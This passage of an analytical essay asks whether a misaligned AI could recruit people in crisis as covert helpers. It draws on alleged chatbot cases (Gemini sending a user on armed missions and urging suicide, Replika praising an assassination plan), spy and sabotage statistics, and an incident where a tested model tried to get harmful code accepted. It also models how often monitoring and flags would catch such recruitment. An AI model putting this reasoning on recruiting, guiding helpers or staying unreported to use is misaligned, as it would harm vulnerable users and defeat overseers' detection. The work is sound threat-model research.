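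By late September he was going on missions to free his AI "wife". On 29 September he went to a storage area near the airport, wearing tactical gear and carrying knives. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and leave no witnesses, but no truck came.

Over the next few days, Gemini gave him more assignments, which he tried to carry out. It then told him he could leave his body and join Gemini. He expressed doubts several times and worried about how his death would affect his family. He killed himself on 2 October, three days after the trip to the airport and about two months after he first used Gemini.

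Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It described the exchanges as fantasy role-playing, according to Wallman. Google also said it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Both sides' accounts could be true if the chatbot referred him to the hotline and then went back to the story.

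Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the family's lawyers argued that Gemini's output is not speech and that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect a dangerous product. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google replied in July that the family could not base its claim on the words and ideas in a conversation with a general-purpose AI model. The case had not reached trial, so nobody had tested the family's account against the full record of the conversations. If Google wins on free speech grounds, the court may never rule on how Gemini affected Gavalas.

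### The North Carolina and Windsor cases

In November 2026 James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. He had survived an alleged poisoning the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). The couple were heading for divorce. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises his claim that ChatGPT first fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then wrote a personalised plan for killing him and getting away with it. OpenAI said it had banned the user and was cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

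The lawsuit is new, and its account comes from one side of a broken marriage. Gates has an obvious interest in showing that his wife's complaints about him were delusions. If his account is right, the order of events matters a great deal. ChatGPT was a tool if she had already decided to kill him when she asked it for help, but it also helped give her the motive if it first persuaded her that she was in danger.

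The English case began on Christmas Day 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise".

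Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and two other charges. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, and continue in prison once he was well enough. The judge concluded that Chail had been psychotic during the offence but had thought about killing before he became psychotic. Chail had already tried to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Army, hoping to get close to the royal family. Sarai therefore encouraged a plan that he brought to it. Those who fear such encouragement can point out that even an app far simpler than today's chatbots approved of an assassination, and that he went ahead.

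### Whether the chatbot caused the act

A chatbot could cause a harmful act that would never otherwise have happened, hasten one that was coming anyway, or be in use while someone carries out a decision it did not affect. To tell these apart, we would need to know what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

In the Windsor case, Chail's motive and first steps came before he began talking to Sarai, so the app didn't give him the idea. It may still have brought the attack forward or kept him from losing his nerve. If he had told a friend what he told Sarai, the friend might have called the police. So even if the chatbot changed nothing in his mind, it could have made a difference by taking the place of someone who would have intervened.

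Gavalas's case is the strongest evidence of a chatbot causing an act, if the allegations are true. There is no sign in the reports that he was planning violence in August 2025. The mission also makes no sense without Gemini, because its purpose was to free Gemini. He may instead have been developing a psychotic illness for other reasons, and the chatbot became part of it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as believing that a radio or television was sending them messages. Unlike those devices, Gemini could reply to him, and it allegedly named a place and gave him a task when he got there. Even if he would have become ill anyway, it is hard to see why he would have gone to that storage site with knives without Gemini.

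We also don't know whether he would have used his weapons. According to the headline on O'Brien's report, he resisted the call for mass casualties, but the family's lawyers say only that no truck arrived. He followed the instructions as far as going to the site armed, but his willingness to carry out the attack was never tested.

The full conversations would help settle some of this by showing who first suggested each step, whether Gemini resisted, and whether Gavalas ever treated the missions as a game. His medical history and accounts from people who saw him that summer would help too. A lawsuit may bring out this evidence, but the first version to reach the newspapers comes from lawyers who have chosen the most damaging passages.

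A few terrible cases are also weak evidence of how often a chatbot's urging leads to harm. OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that about 560,000 ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if 1,000 of these people a year committed a violent act after talking to it, far more than the known cases, there would be more than 500 people showing such signs in a single week for every act. We don't know how many of the others the chatbot encouraged to do harm, so we can't calculate the share who resisted. If one person acted, the urging would be very dangerous if only ten people had received it, but would hardly ever work if 100,000 had.

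Some deaths will also follow conversations with a chatbot by coincidence. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 1,400 would die each week even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it about their troubles. A chatbot therefore shouldn't be blamed merely because a troubled person used it, but coincidence does not account for conversations in which it allegedly encouraged suicide.

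### Whether Gemini wanted to be free

The details of the Gavalas case suggest that Gemini was not seriously trying to escape, although the case resembles what people fear from a misaligned AI. Gavalas was going through a divorce and fell in love with the chatbot, which then sent him out armed to free it. But freeing an AI would require someone with access to Google's computers, and Gavalas worked in debt relief. There is no sign that the truck or the robot existed, and intercepting a truck would have gained nothing the model could use. Gemini then allegedly encouraged Gavalas to die, though he was its only helper and a system seriously trying to escape would have had good reason to keep him alive.

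The story of a conscious machine held captive by a corporation is also common in science fiction, which language models learn from. A model that continues whatever story it and the user have built could produce the missions without having a goal outside the conversation. This would fit Google's description of role-playing, although it would be no defence if Gavalas thought the story was real. The incompetence of the plan doesn't rule out such a goal, since a confused AI could in principle have one and pursue it badly. But the family's account gives us no reason to prefer that explanation.

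Neither of the other cases suggests that the AI had its own aims. Chail and Gates's wife each had a target that came from their own lives or beliefs, and neither Replika nor ChatGPT had anything to gain from the victim's death. Williams and colleagues found that training a chatbot only to win users' approval can lead it to encourage people in this way.

The most important feature of the Gavalas case for the recruitment argument is how far he allegedly went without anyone paying or meeting him. If the family's allegations are true, a commercial chatbot talked a distressed man into an armed mission in about two months, apparently without trying to. An AI that was trying to might succeed more often, and could choose a mission that served some purpose. Sceptics can reasonably say, however, that no experiment has shown a chatbot getting a person to commit a serious crime.

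### Conversations that calm people

Talking to a chatbot can also make someone in trouble less likely to do harm. Wilder made a similar point about the internet, writing that some people online steer a person in crisis toward lawful ways out. Unlike most friends, a chatbot is available in the middle of the night, when people make decisions like Carney's, and it can suggest seeing a lawyer or debt adviser, or getting some sleep.

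There is experimental evidence that a chatbot can weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI, which answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This matters because a false belief that one's employer is corrupt, or that one's husband is dangerous, can give a person an excuse to betray them. However, Costello and others found in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whoever trains and instructs the model largely decides whether it weakens false beliefs or encourages them.

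Chatbots can ease distress too. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a randomised trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had improved considerably more among the people who used it than among those on a waiting list. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Therabot was trained for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since some of the benefit may come simply from getting attention.

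Replika, the app that responded approvingly to Chail's plan, has also helped some users. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used it, and 30 said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from attempting or considering suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have stopped using it beforehand. Still, it would be odd to dismiss these students' accounts of their own lives while accepting grieving families' accounts of a chatbot's influence.

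If chatbots calm far more people than they inflame, their spread could mean that fewer people in crisis do something drastic, such as volunteering to spy. Anyone trying to recruit people in crisis would then find it harder, including a misaligned AI that most people didn't use. This is less reassuring about the AI that people did use, because good average results can hide harm to a few users. In Therabot's trial, 106 people used the chatbot. In a trial of that size, a model that singled out 2 percent of users for harmful advice, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, would have harmed about two people, and the average result could still have looked excellent.

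## Whether the people reached would be useful helpers

Even if an AI can talk someone in crisis into acting, that person may not be able to do what it needs. Sceptics argue that an AI would mostly reach people without access to anything valuable, because few people have such access. They also expect the few who do have it to do the job badly, because the state that makes someone easy to persuade should also make them worse at careful work and at keeping secrets.

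### How much access matters

In 2015, about one American adult in 200 had access to top-secret information. If crises were as common among them as among everyone else, an AI that picked 1,000 Americans in crisis without knowing their jobs would find about five people with that access. Most of them would not have the particular secret it needed. Far fewer people have access to an AI company's unreleased model. An AI that could see where its users worked could choose them by employer, but it could not increase the number of people with access.

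Herbig's study seems at first to suggest that access matters less than this. Of the 209 offenders it covers, 62 had no security clearance when they began, and their share more than doubled from the earliest group to the latest, which includes a pizza parlour clerk, a taekwondo instructor and a truck driver. Herbig also lists the source of information for each of the 62.

| Source of information | All 62 without a clearance | The 29 since 1990 |
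|---|---|---|
| An accomplice who had, or used to have, access | 22 | 5 |
| Memory or papers from their own earlier access | 12 | 6 |
| Theft | 5 | 1 |
| Material that was not classified | 21 | 16 |
| None (they only claimed to have access) | 2 | 1 |

More than half of the recent offenders without clearances dealt in unclassified material. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, sent North Korea publicly available information about American intentions towards it, and his handlers paid him at least $18,000. An AI with an internet connection could read such information itself. Of the 12 recent offenders who dealt in classified information, 11 had once had access themselves or worked with somebody who had. People like the pizza parlour clerk would therefore probably be of little use to an AI that needs classified information.

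A job title can still be a poor guide to what secrets someone can reach. Randy Jeffries was a poorly paid messenger for a Washington company that transcribed congressional testimony. He had lost a job as an FBI clerk and spent several years in drug rehabilitation. He had no clearance, but his employer was so careless that after two months he took home a stack of classified pages. He then telephoned the Soviet Military Office to say he was coming over. The FBI noticed his visit, and its agents posed as Soviet buyers and arrested him. He told them he had already handed over more than 40 pages, so he may have delivered secrets despite being a very clumsy spy.

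People without access can also lead a recruiter to people who have it, or gain it themselves later. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She befriended and recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who went on to spy for Cuba for 17 years. Cuba also recruited a middle-aged couple, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, and told Kendall to look for a Washington job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985. An AI could try to gain access in these ways, but it would need helpers who stayed loyal and discreet for years.

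### Whether people in crisis can do careful work

Wilder's observation that handlers work hard to steady their agents suggests that distress is bad for spying. Laboratory research gives this some support. In 2016 Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas combined 51 experiments on acute stress, in which volunteers typically give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in icy water. Stress weakened working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and made people slower to adapt when a task changed. It slightly improved their ability to hold back an automatic movement. In another review that year, Starcke and Brand found that stressed people took more risks and sought rewards more, even when this left them worse off, though the average effect was small.

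Somebody stealing secrets has to remember a plan and change it when something goes wrong, so these results count against using people in crisis. However, a few minutes in front of unfriendly judges are very different from months of approaching bankruptcy. A 2013 study by Mani and colleagues came closer to real hardship. It tested Indian sugarcane farmers before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterward, and found that they reasoned worse before it. But other researchers have often failed to replicate the results of related experiments on scarcity, and none of this work tested whether people could carry out a secret task.

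Herbig's figures give a rough idea of how well spies perform. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 48 passed information and the authorities stopped the other 19 first. Fourteen of the 48 lasted less than a year, so about half of the 67 either delivered nothing or had a very short career. Herbig does not compare people in crisis with the rest, so we can't tell whether distress contributed to this poor record.

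The largest difference in Herbig's data is between periods. The authorities stopped only 9 percent of those who began before 1980, but 39 percent of those who began during the 1980s. She attributes the change to an influx of young enlisted men who wanted money and usually failed. They may have had debts, but they were also inexperienced, which is another explanation for the difference.

Many of those who failed had offered their secrets to an undercover agent. Brian Orr, a computer engineer, lost his access to an Air Force satellite network in 2011 and retired. He took data that could have let somebody seriously disrupt the network, then sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent he thought represented China. A helper recruited by an AI would not need to find a buyer, so he could not fail in this way. Herbig's figures also leave out undetected spies, so the true success rate is higher.

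A personal crisis does not always stop someone from being a useful helper. Thomas Dolce did most of his spying while his wife was dying. Jim Nicholson blamed a bitter and costly divorce for his decision to start selling secrets in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph 16 months later, but before his arrest in November 1996 he gave Russia the names and assignments of all the CIA trainees he had worked with. Both men passed on material they handled at work, which probably took much less planning than breaking into an unfamiliar building. Even someone who is delusional may be able to follow simple directions, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did when he went armed to the airport.

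The claim that people in crisis are incompetent is the weaker part of the objection. Distress probably makes a helper less reliable, but an employee in crisis may still be able to copy a file he opens every day.

### Saboteurs hired for a single job

Supporters of the argument can also reply that many useful tasks need little access or skill. The best evidence for this comes from Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Russia then relied more on people it recruited online, often through the messaging app Telegram. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls some of them "agents for a day".

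ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) gives one of the fullest counts. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, and the think tank GLOBSEC found 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identified 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because many become public only after a long investigation. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely find out who was responsible.

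Ukraine's security service says Russia has commissioned more than 1,400 crimes in Ukraine since 2023. The service has an interest in blaming Russia, but court records also point to online recruitment. The Insider reports that another news outlet found 25 sabotage convictions in Ukrainian verdicts from 2026, and that 19 of the verdicts mentioned recruitment through Telegram.

The largest group in ICCT's count is people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe. Most were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Twenty-five of the 172 perpetrators were 21 or younger, including 11 who were under 18. Forty-four had criminal records, and 26 clearly supported the Kremlin. About half of all perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards.

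These people often completed the tasks their recruiters gave them. In an earlier version of the same count, reported by DW, they carried out 89 of 110 known acts and the authorities foiled 21. The researchers think the authorities foiled many more, since intelligence services don't always announce their successes. The acts ranged from graffiti to attempted attacks on critical infrastructure, so the success rate for difficult jobs could be much lower. Nobody can calculate what share of the saboteurs got caught, because the 172 include only people whom investigators identified.

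Some of the damage was serious. On 20 March 2024 three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia, though Dylan Earl, who had recruited them, did. That summer, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo companies and aviation authorities tightened security.

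The campaign has not achieved its main purpose. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. The paper also found that arson attacks had risen from seven to 14 in a year, and incidents involving explosives from four to 11.

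Russia can benefit even from failed attacks, which RUSI's paper notes can still frighten the public, use up police time and show how quickly the authorities respond. A misaligned AI that wanted to spread fear might benefit in the same way. But if it wanted a copy of a model or a particular laboratory sample, a failed attempt would gain it nothing and might put people on guard.

Russia also has more resources than a lone AI would, including intelligence officers, couriers, money and contacts in criminal gangs and prisons. About 90 percent of the perpetrators in ICCT's count acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups. The cases show that a distant recruiter can get strangers to commit simple crimes, but they don't show that a chatbot could run such a campaign alone.

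### Crisis or money

Money explains these cases better than crisis does. A former Polish intelligence officer cited by RUSI thinks money was the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitments in Poland. ICCT found that even among pro-Kremlin perpetrators, nearly all also acted for payment. The sums were often small, such as $400 for installing a camera, and most of those who travelled for a job received only a few hundred euros.

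Hardship helps to explain why so little was enough. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that recruiters turned to criminals, the unemployed and migrants. Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that recruiters use Telegram to contact people with personal or social difficulties and offer them well-paid work. But someone can be poor for years without being in the urgent state that Wilder calls a crisis. The published counts don't show whether something had just gone wrong in each person's life, or how many equally poor people ignored the same offers. Fleeing a war or falling deep into debt is surely a crisis for some people, so crises may have mattered even where the records mention only money.

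A recruiter who advertises also has little need to know who is in trouble, because people who need money badly will answer. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, calls this mass recruitment "trash fishing" in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*. Few people agree, but each attempt costs almost nothing. This supports the part of the argument that depends on making many attempts, but not the part that depends on hearing people's confidences.

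An AI might not need much money, since many recruits never received what their recruiters promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 got a used car instead of €10,000. Unpaid helpers are unlikely to come back, though, and they have a reason to talk. Russia also tended to offer people small paid tasks before larger ones, which would not work if the first payment never arrived.

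### Whether an AI could supply the missing skill

An AI could make up for a helper's poor planning by making the plan and telling him what to do at each step. Acute stress weakens working memory, and written instructions reduce how much a person has to keep in mind. In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues tested checklists in simulated operating-theatre emergencies. Surgical teams missed 23 percent of critical steps when they worked from memory and 6 percent when they had checklists.

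Suppose a helper has an independent 10 percent chance of ruining each step of a task, and one mistake makes the whole task fail. He would complete a one-step errand 90 percent of the time, but a 20-step task only 12 percent of the time. If guidance reduced his mistakes by about as much as the checklists did, to 2.5 percent per step, he would complete the 20-step task 60 percent of the time. Guidance would therefore help most with long tasks, if instructions could prevent the mistakes he was likely to make.

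The surgical teams already knew how to do each step, and guidance seems to help less when people don't. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and novices may learn more from today's much stronger models, especially if they can show their work through a phone's camera, but they would still need practice to develop a steady hand.

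Potential helpers may lack willingness rather than know-how. ICCT describes a network of Telegram channels that posed as British right-wing extremists, offered money for attacks on mosques and police vehicles, and circulated weapons instructions. ICCT connects one incident with the network, graffiti at several Islamic sites in London. Most readers of such channels may have been unwilling to do anything worse.

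Nathaniel Nicholson had one of the best human coaches available, his father Jim, who had trained young CIA officers before going to prison for spying. In 2006, when Nathaniel was 22 and an injury had just ended his Army career, Jim began teaching him how to deal with the Russians. Nathaniel learned well enough to meet Russian handlers in several countries over about two years and bring home $47,000, but the FBI was tapping his phone, reading his email and following him on his travels.

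Jim's expertise could not protect his son because neither of them knew about the surveillance. An AI guiding a helper would have the same difficulty, because it would depend on what the helper noticed and reported, and people in crisis may notice less. It also could not easily help when a guard asked the helper an unexpected question. It could suggest an answer in advance, but the helper would have to give it convincingly.

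### Which tasks remain possible

The objection applies very differently to different tasks.

| Task | Main obstacle | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a parcel or taking a photograph | Getting someone to agree | Very weak |
| Vandalism or arson at an unguarded site | Willingness to commit a crime | Weak |
| A single act by an insider, such as copying a file | Finding someone with the right access | Strong for most users, weak for the right insider |
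| Skilled laboratory work | Training and equipment | Strong for novices, weaker for trained staff |
| Spying for years | Lasting access, discretion and loyalty | Strong, but with known exceptions |

An AI would have plenty of people to choose from for errands, but it would gain little from knowing about their crises, since a stranger who wanted a few hundred euros could do the same work. A crisis might help it recruit someone for long-term spying, but would then make that person harder to rely on.

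Knowing about a user's crisis would be most useful to an AI that needed an insider to perform a single act. The insider would have to be strongly persuaded, but he might already have the access and skill to do it in an evening. The main protection is that very few such people exist. It would be unwise to assume that his distress would make him fail if an AI did find and persuade him.

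## Whether the conversations would give the attempt away

An AI that tried to recruit its users could be exposed by stored conversations, by automatic flags on worrying conversations, or by people who notice something or hear about it from the helper. This evidence prevents a harmful act only if somebody looks at it and responds in time. In several well-documented cases, the evidence existed, but nobody looked at it, or somebody looked and decided not to act.

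### Stored conversations

Companies that run chatbots normally keep copies of conversations, at least for a while. If someone runs a model on a private machine, no provider has a record of the conversations.

People outside the company rarely see these copies. In the second half of 2025, governments and police forces made 75 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62, covering 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million weekly ChatGPT users. In the same period, it received ten emergency requests, which matter most when there may still be time to prevent something, and disclosed data in response to one. Content requests nearly doubled to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

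Investigators need a reason to ask for someone's conversations, so the stored text is most useful after something has gone wrong, and even then they may not get it. In February 2026, Canadian police say, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's attorney general asked OpenAI for her ChatGPT history, and OpenAI refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). According to The Canadian Press (2026), parts of the alleged conversations appeared days later in an article that the attorney general said had shocked her. The Canadian Press later reported that the province's privacy commissioner had also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and that OpenAI was challenging the order at the end of October.

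An employer would probably find it even harder. A company that suspected an engineer of copying its secrets could examine his work computer, but it normally couldn't see what he had told a chatbot at home.

### The flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account

No company could pay people to read hundreds of millions of users' conversations, so software chooses which ones a reviewer might see. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges that this process failed completely. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, Google's moderation system put 38 "sensitive query" flags on his account between August and early October 2025, about five a week, for self-harm, violence or illegal activity. The family alleges that Google never restricted the account and that no human reviewed the exchanges, even after he had gone armed to the airport. AI Law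 Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* gives the same number, but it isn't independent confirmation because it draws on the same complaint.

It is unclear what the flags meant. The family also alleges that Google's self-harm detection never went off (quoted in Angelo, 2026). Both allegations could be true if "sensitive query" is a general label rather than an alarm. In *Critical System Bug*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini wrongly gave the same label to records about health and a disability pension. One user's account of what may have been a fault is weak evidence. But if ordinary questions about health can receive the label, many accounts may have dozens of these flags, and Google's staff could not have treated each flag as an emergency.

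Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* describes safeguards meant to guide distressed users to professional help but does not mention the flags. The family's lawyer has said it is unclear whether the worst conversations reached Google's human reviewers, according to Fortune (2026). Google's internal records would show what each flag meant and whether anyone read the flagged conversations.

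If the allegations are true, they weaken the sceptics' case considerably. Conversations about armed missions and leaving no witnesses are about as conspicuous as any a recruiting AI could produce, and much more alarming than a chatbot asking an engineer to copy a file would be.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

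The conversations described gun violence, and OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the Canadian authorities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the case, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, though Edelson is the law firm that represents the Gavalas family and is not a neutral source. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit, filed in September 2026 and not yet tested in court, that the review team recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leadership refused.

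OpenAI's rule at the time for referring users to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company argued that if it referred users too often, officers might turn up unannounced and distress young people who had done nothing. The concern is reasonable because most people who write about violence never commit any, and a company that reported all of them would do a lot of harm. But the rule required a level of certainty that a conversation can rarely provide.

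Van Rootselaar also evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

The case shows that a company can detect a dangerous user, have people read the conversations, and still not alert anyone who might have intervened. It is less clear that alerting the police would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia's lawyers argue that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," but about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and officers who visited in June might have found nothing they could act on.

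O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already changed its rules in the months before her letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers could now refer someone to the police even if the conversation did not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automatic detection should be.

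### What OpenAI does with a flag now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in stages. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against fixed criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may also tell parents if a teenager with a linked account seems acutely distressed, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact.

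The time it takes to read conversations limits how many flags reviewers can check. Suppose, for illustration, that software flagged one in 1,000 of 800 million weekly users and that a reviewer spent ten minutes on each. OpenAI would need more than 3,300 full-time reviewers. It would need fewer if the software flagged fewer conversations, but the software would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

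OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown of the outcomes, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals came in time to prevent anything. A first full report is due in early 2027. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account after repeated cases. This would allow a faster response, because software can end a conversation at once, while a human reviewer may not reach it for hours or days.

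OpenAI designed these measures to catch people who misuse ChatGPT, so they would work less well if ChatGPT were the one trying to recruit a user. Reviewers see the surrounding conversation as well as the user's words, so they could notice that the chatbot had raised the idea of a crime first. But the conversation would have to be flagged before they saw it, and the software might not react to a user who had only listened. If the reviewers mistook the user for the offender and banned him, that recruitment attempt would end, but the model could still approach other users.

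The rules on telling outsiders also focus on violence and distress. They do not mention warning an employer that someone may be about to steal from it. Theft would break OpenAI's rules on illicit activity, but the usual penalty is a ban, and an engineer who had already agreed to copy a file could still copy it after losing his account.

Recruitment through a crisis would probably need long conversations, and according to Gizmodo, OpenAI once acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. By April 2026 OpenAI said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that build up gradually, sometimes across several conversations, but it gave no results to judge the improvement by.

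### People who notice or are told

Shaw and Sellers cite figures from a 2005 US Secret Service study of insider attacks on information systems in the financial sector. In 37 percent of cases, other people could have noticed the planning. The signs were online in 67 percent of those cases, offline in 11 percent and both in 22 percent. In the 31 percent of attacks where other people had specific information about the plans, those people were coworkers in 64 percent of cases, friends in 21 percent, relatives in 14 percent and someone else involved in the incident in 14 percent.

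Some attacks probably belong to both groups, so the share that left at least one of these signs is between 37 percent, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and 68 percent, if they did not overlap at all. In the remaining 32 to 63 percent, other people had neither noticeable planning to observe nor specific information about the attack. The study covered only attacks that took place, so its figures exclude any case in which a colleague talked someone out of an attack or reported it early enough to stop it. People may therefore be a better protection than these figures suggest.

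Even people who know about a plan may not report it. Shaw and Sellers write that coworkers may keep quiet because they fear ruining someone's career or suffering retaliation, or because they think management favours the person. Chelsea Manning told friends she intended to leak information, and hackers she was in touch with knew of her plans, but the Army did not learn of them in time. John Walker's daughter refused to spy for him in the late 1970s, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1985, after his former wife reported him.

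Users who turned down a chatbot would have fewer reasons to protect it, since reporting it would not harm a colleague's career or send their father to prison. But some would be ashamed of what they had confided, and others might be fond of the chatbot or assume it had made a mistake. An insider who agreed might also tell fewer people than the offenders of 2005 did, because he could already confide in the chatbot.

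Bystanders sometimes notice an attempt that everyone else has missed. In July 2026, a model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and a bystander raised the alarm, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the bystander, a student, told Reuters he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and had begun to doubt himself. He checked again and found that he had been right. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A person going through a divorce, alone with a chatbot he trusts, may be less inclined to check.

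### The arithmetic of discovery

An AI that needs many attempts risks exposure with each one. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of leading to a report, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt stays secret is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* stay secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of approaches | 1 in 100 leads to a report | 1 in 1,000 does | 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
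| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |

The attempt is unlikely to stay secret if the AI makes far more approaches than it takes, on average, to produce one report. This is a serious problem for the argument that an AI could make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly.

The AI might still gain a helper before anyone reported it. If a fraction *s* of approaches produces a helper and a fraction *p* produces a report, the chance that the AI gains a helper before it is reported is *s* ÷ (*s* + *p*). The table applies this formula to the success rates in the earlier example about clearance holders.

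| Share of approaches that gain a helper | 1 in 100 leads to a report | 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 127,000 (a sceptic's assumptions) | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 4,700 (the original assumptions) | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 47 (a supporter's assumptions) | 68% | 96% |

The AI's chance of getting a helper before someone reports it depends on how likely people are to help it rather than report it, not on how many users it can approach. This assumes that the AI approaches one person at a time and that the developer stops it after the first report. A developer that took a week to respond would give the AI another week to approach people.

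Nobody has measured *p*. All the copies of a model would behave in much the same way, so users might nearly all recognise what it was doing or nearly all miss it. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Then 10,000 approaches would have about a 45 percent chance of staying secret, because at the lower value probably nobody would notice. Using the average value of *p*, about 1 in 200, would wrongly suggest that secrecy was practically impossible. A sceptic who is confident of discovery must therefore be confident that people would recognise an approach, because a large number of approaches is not enough.

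### When a report comes too late or means too little

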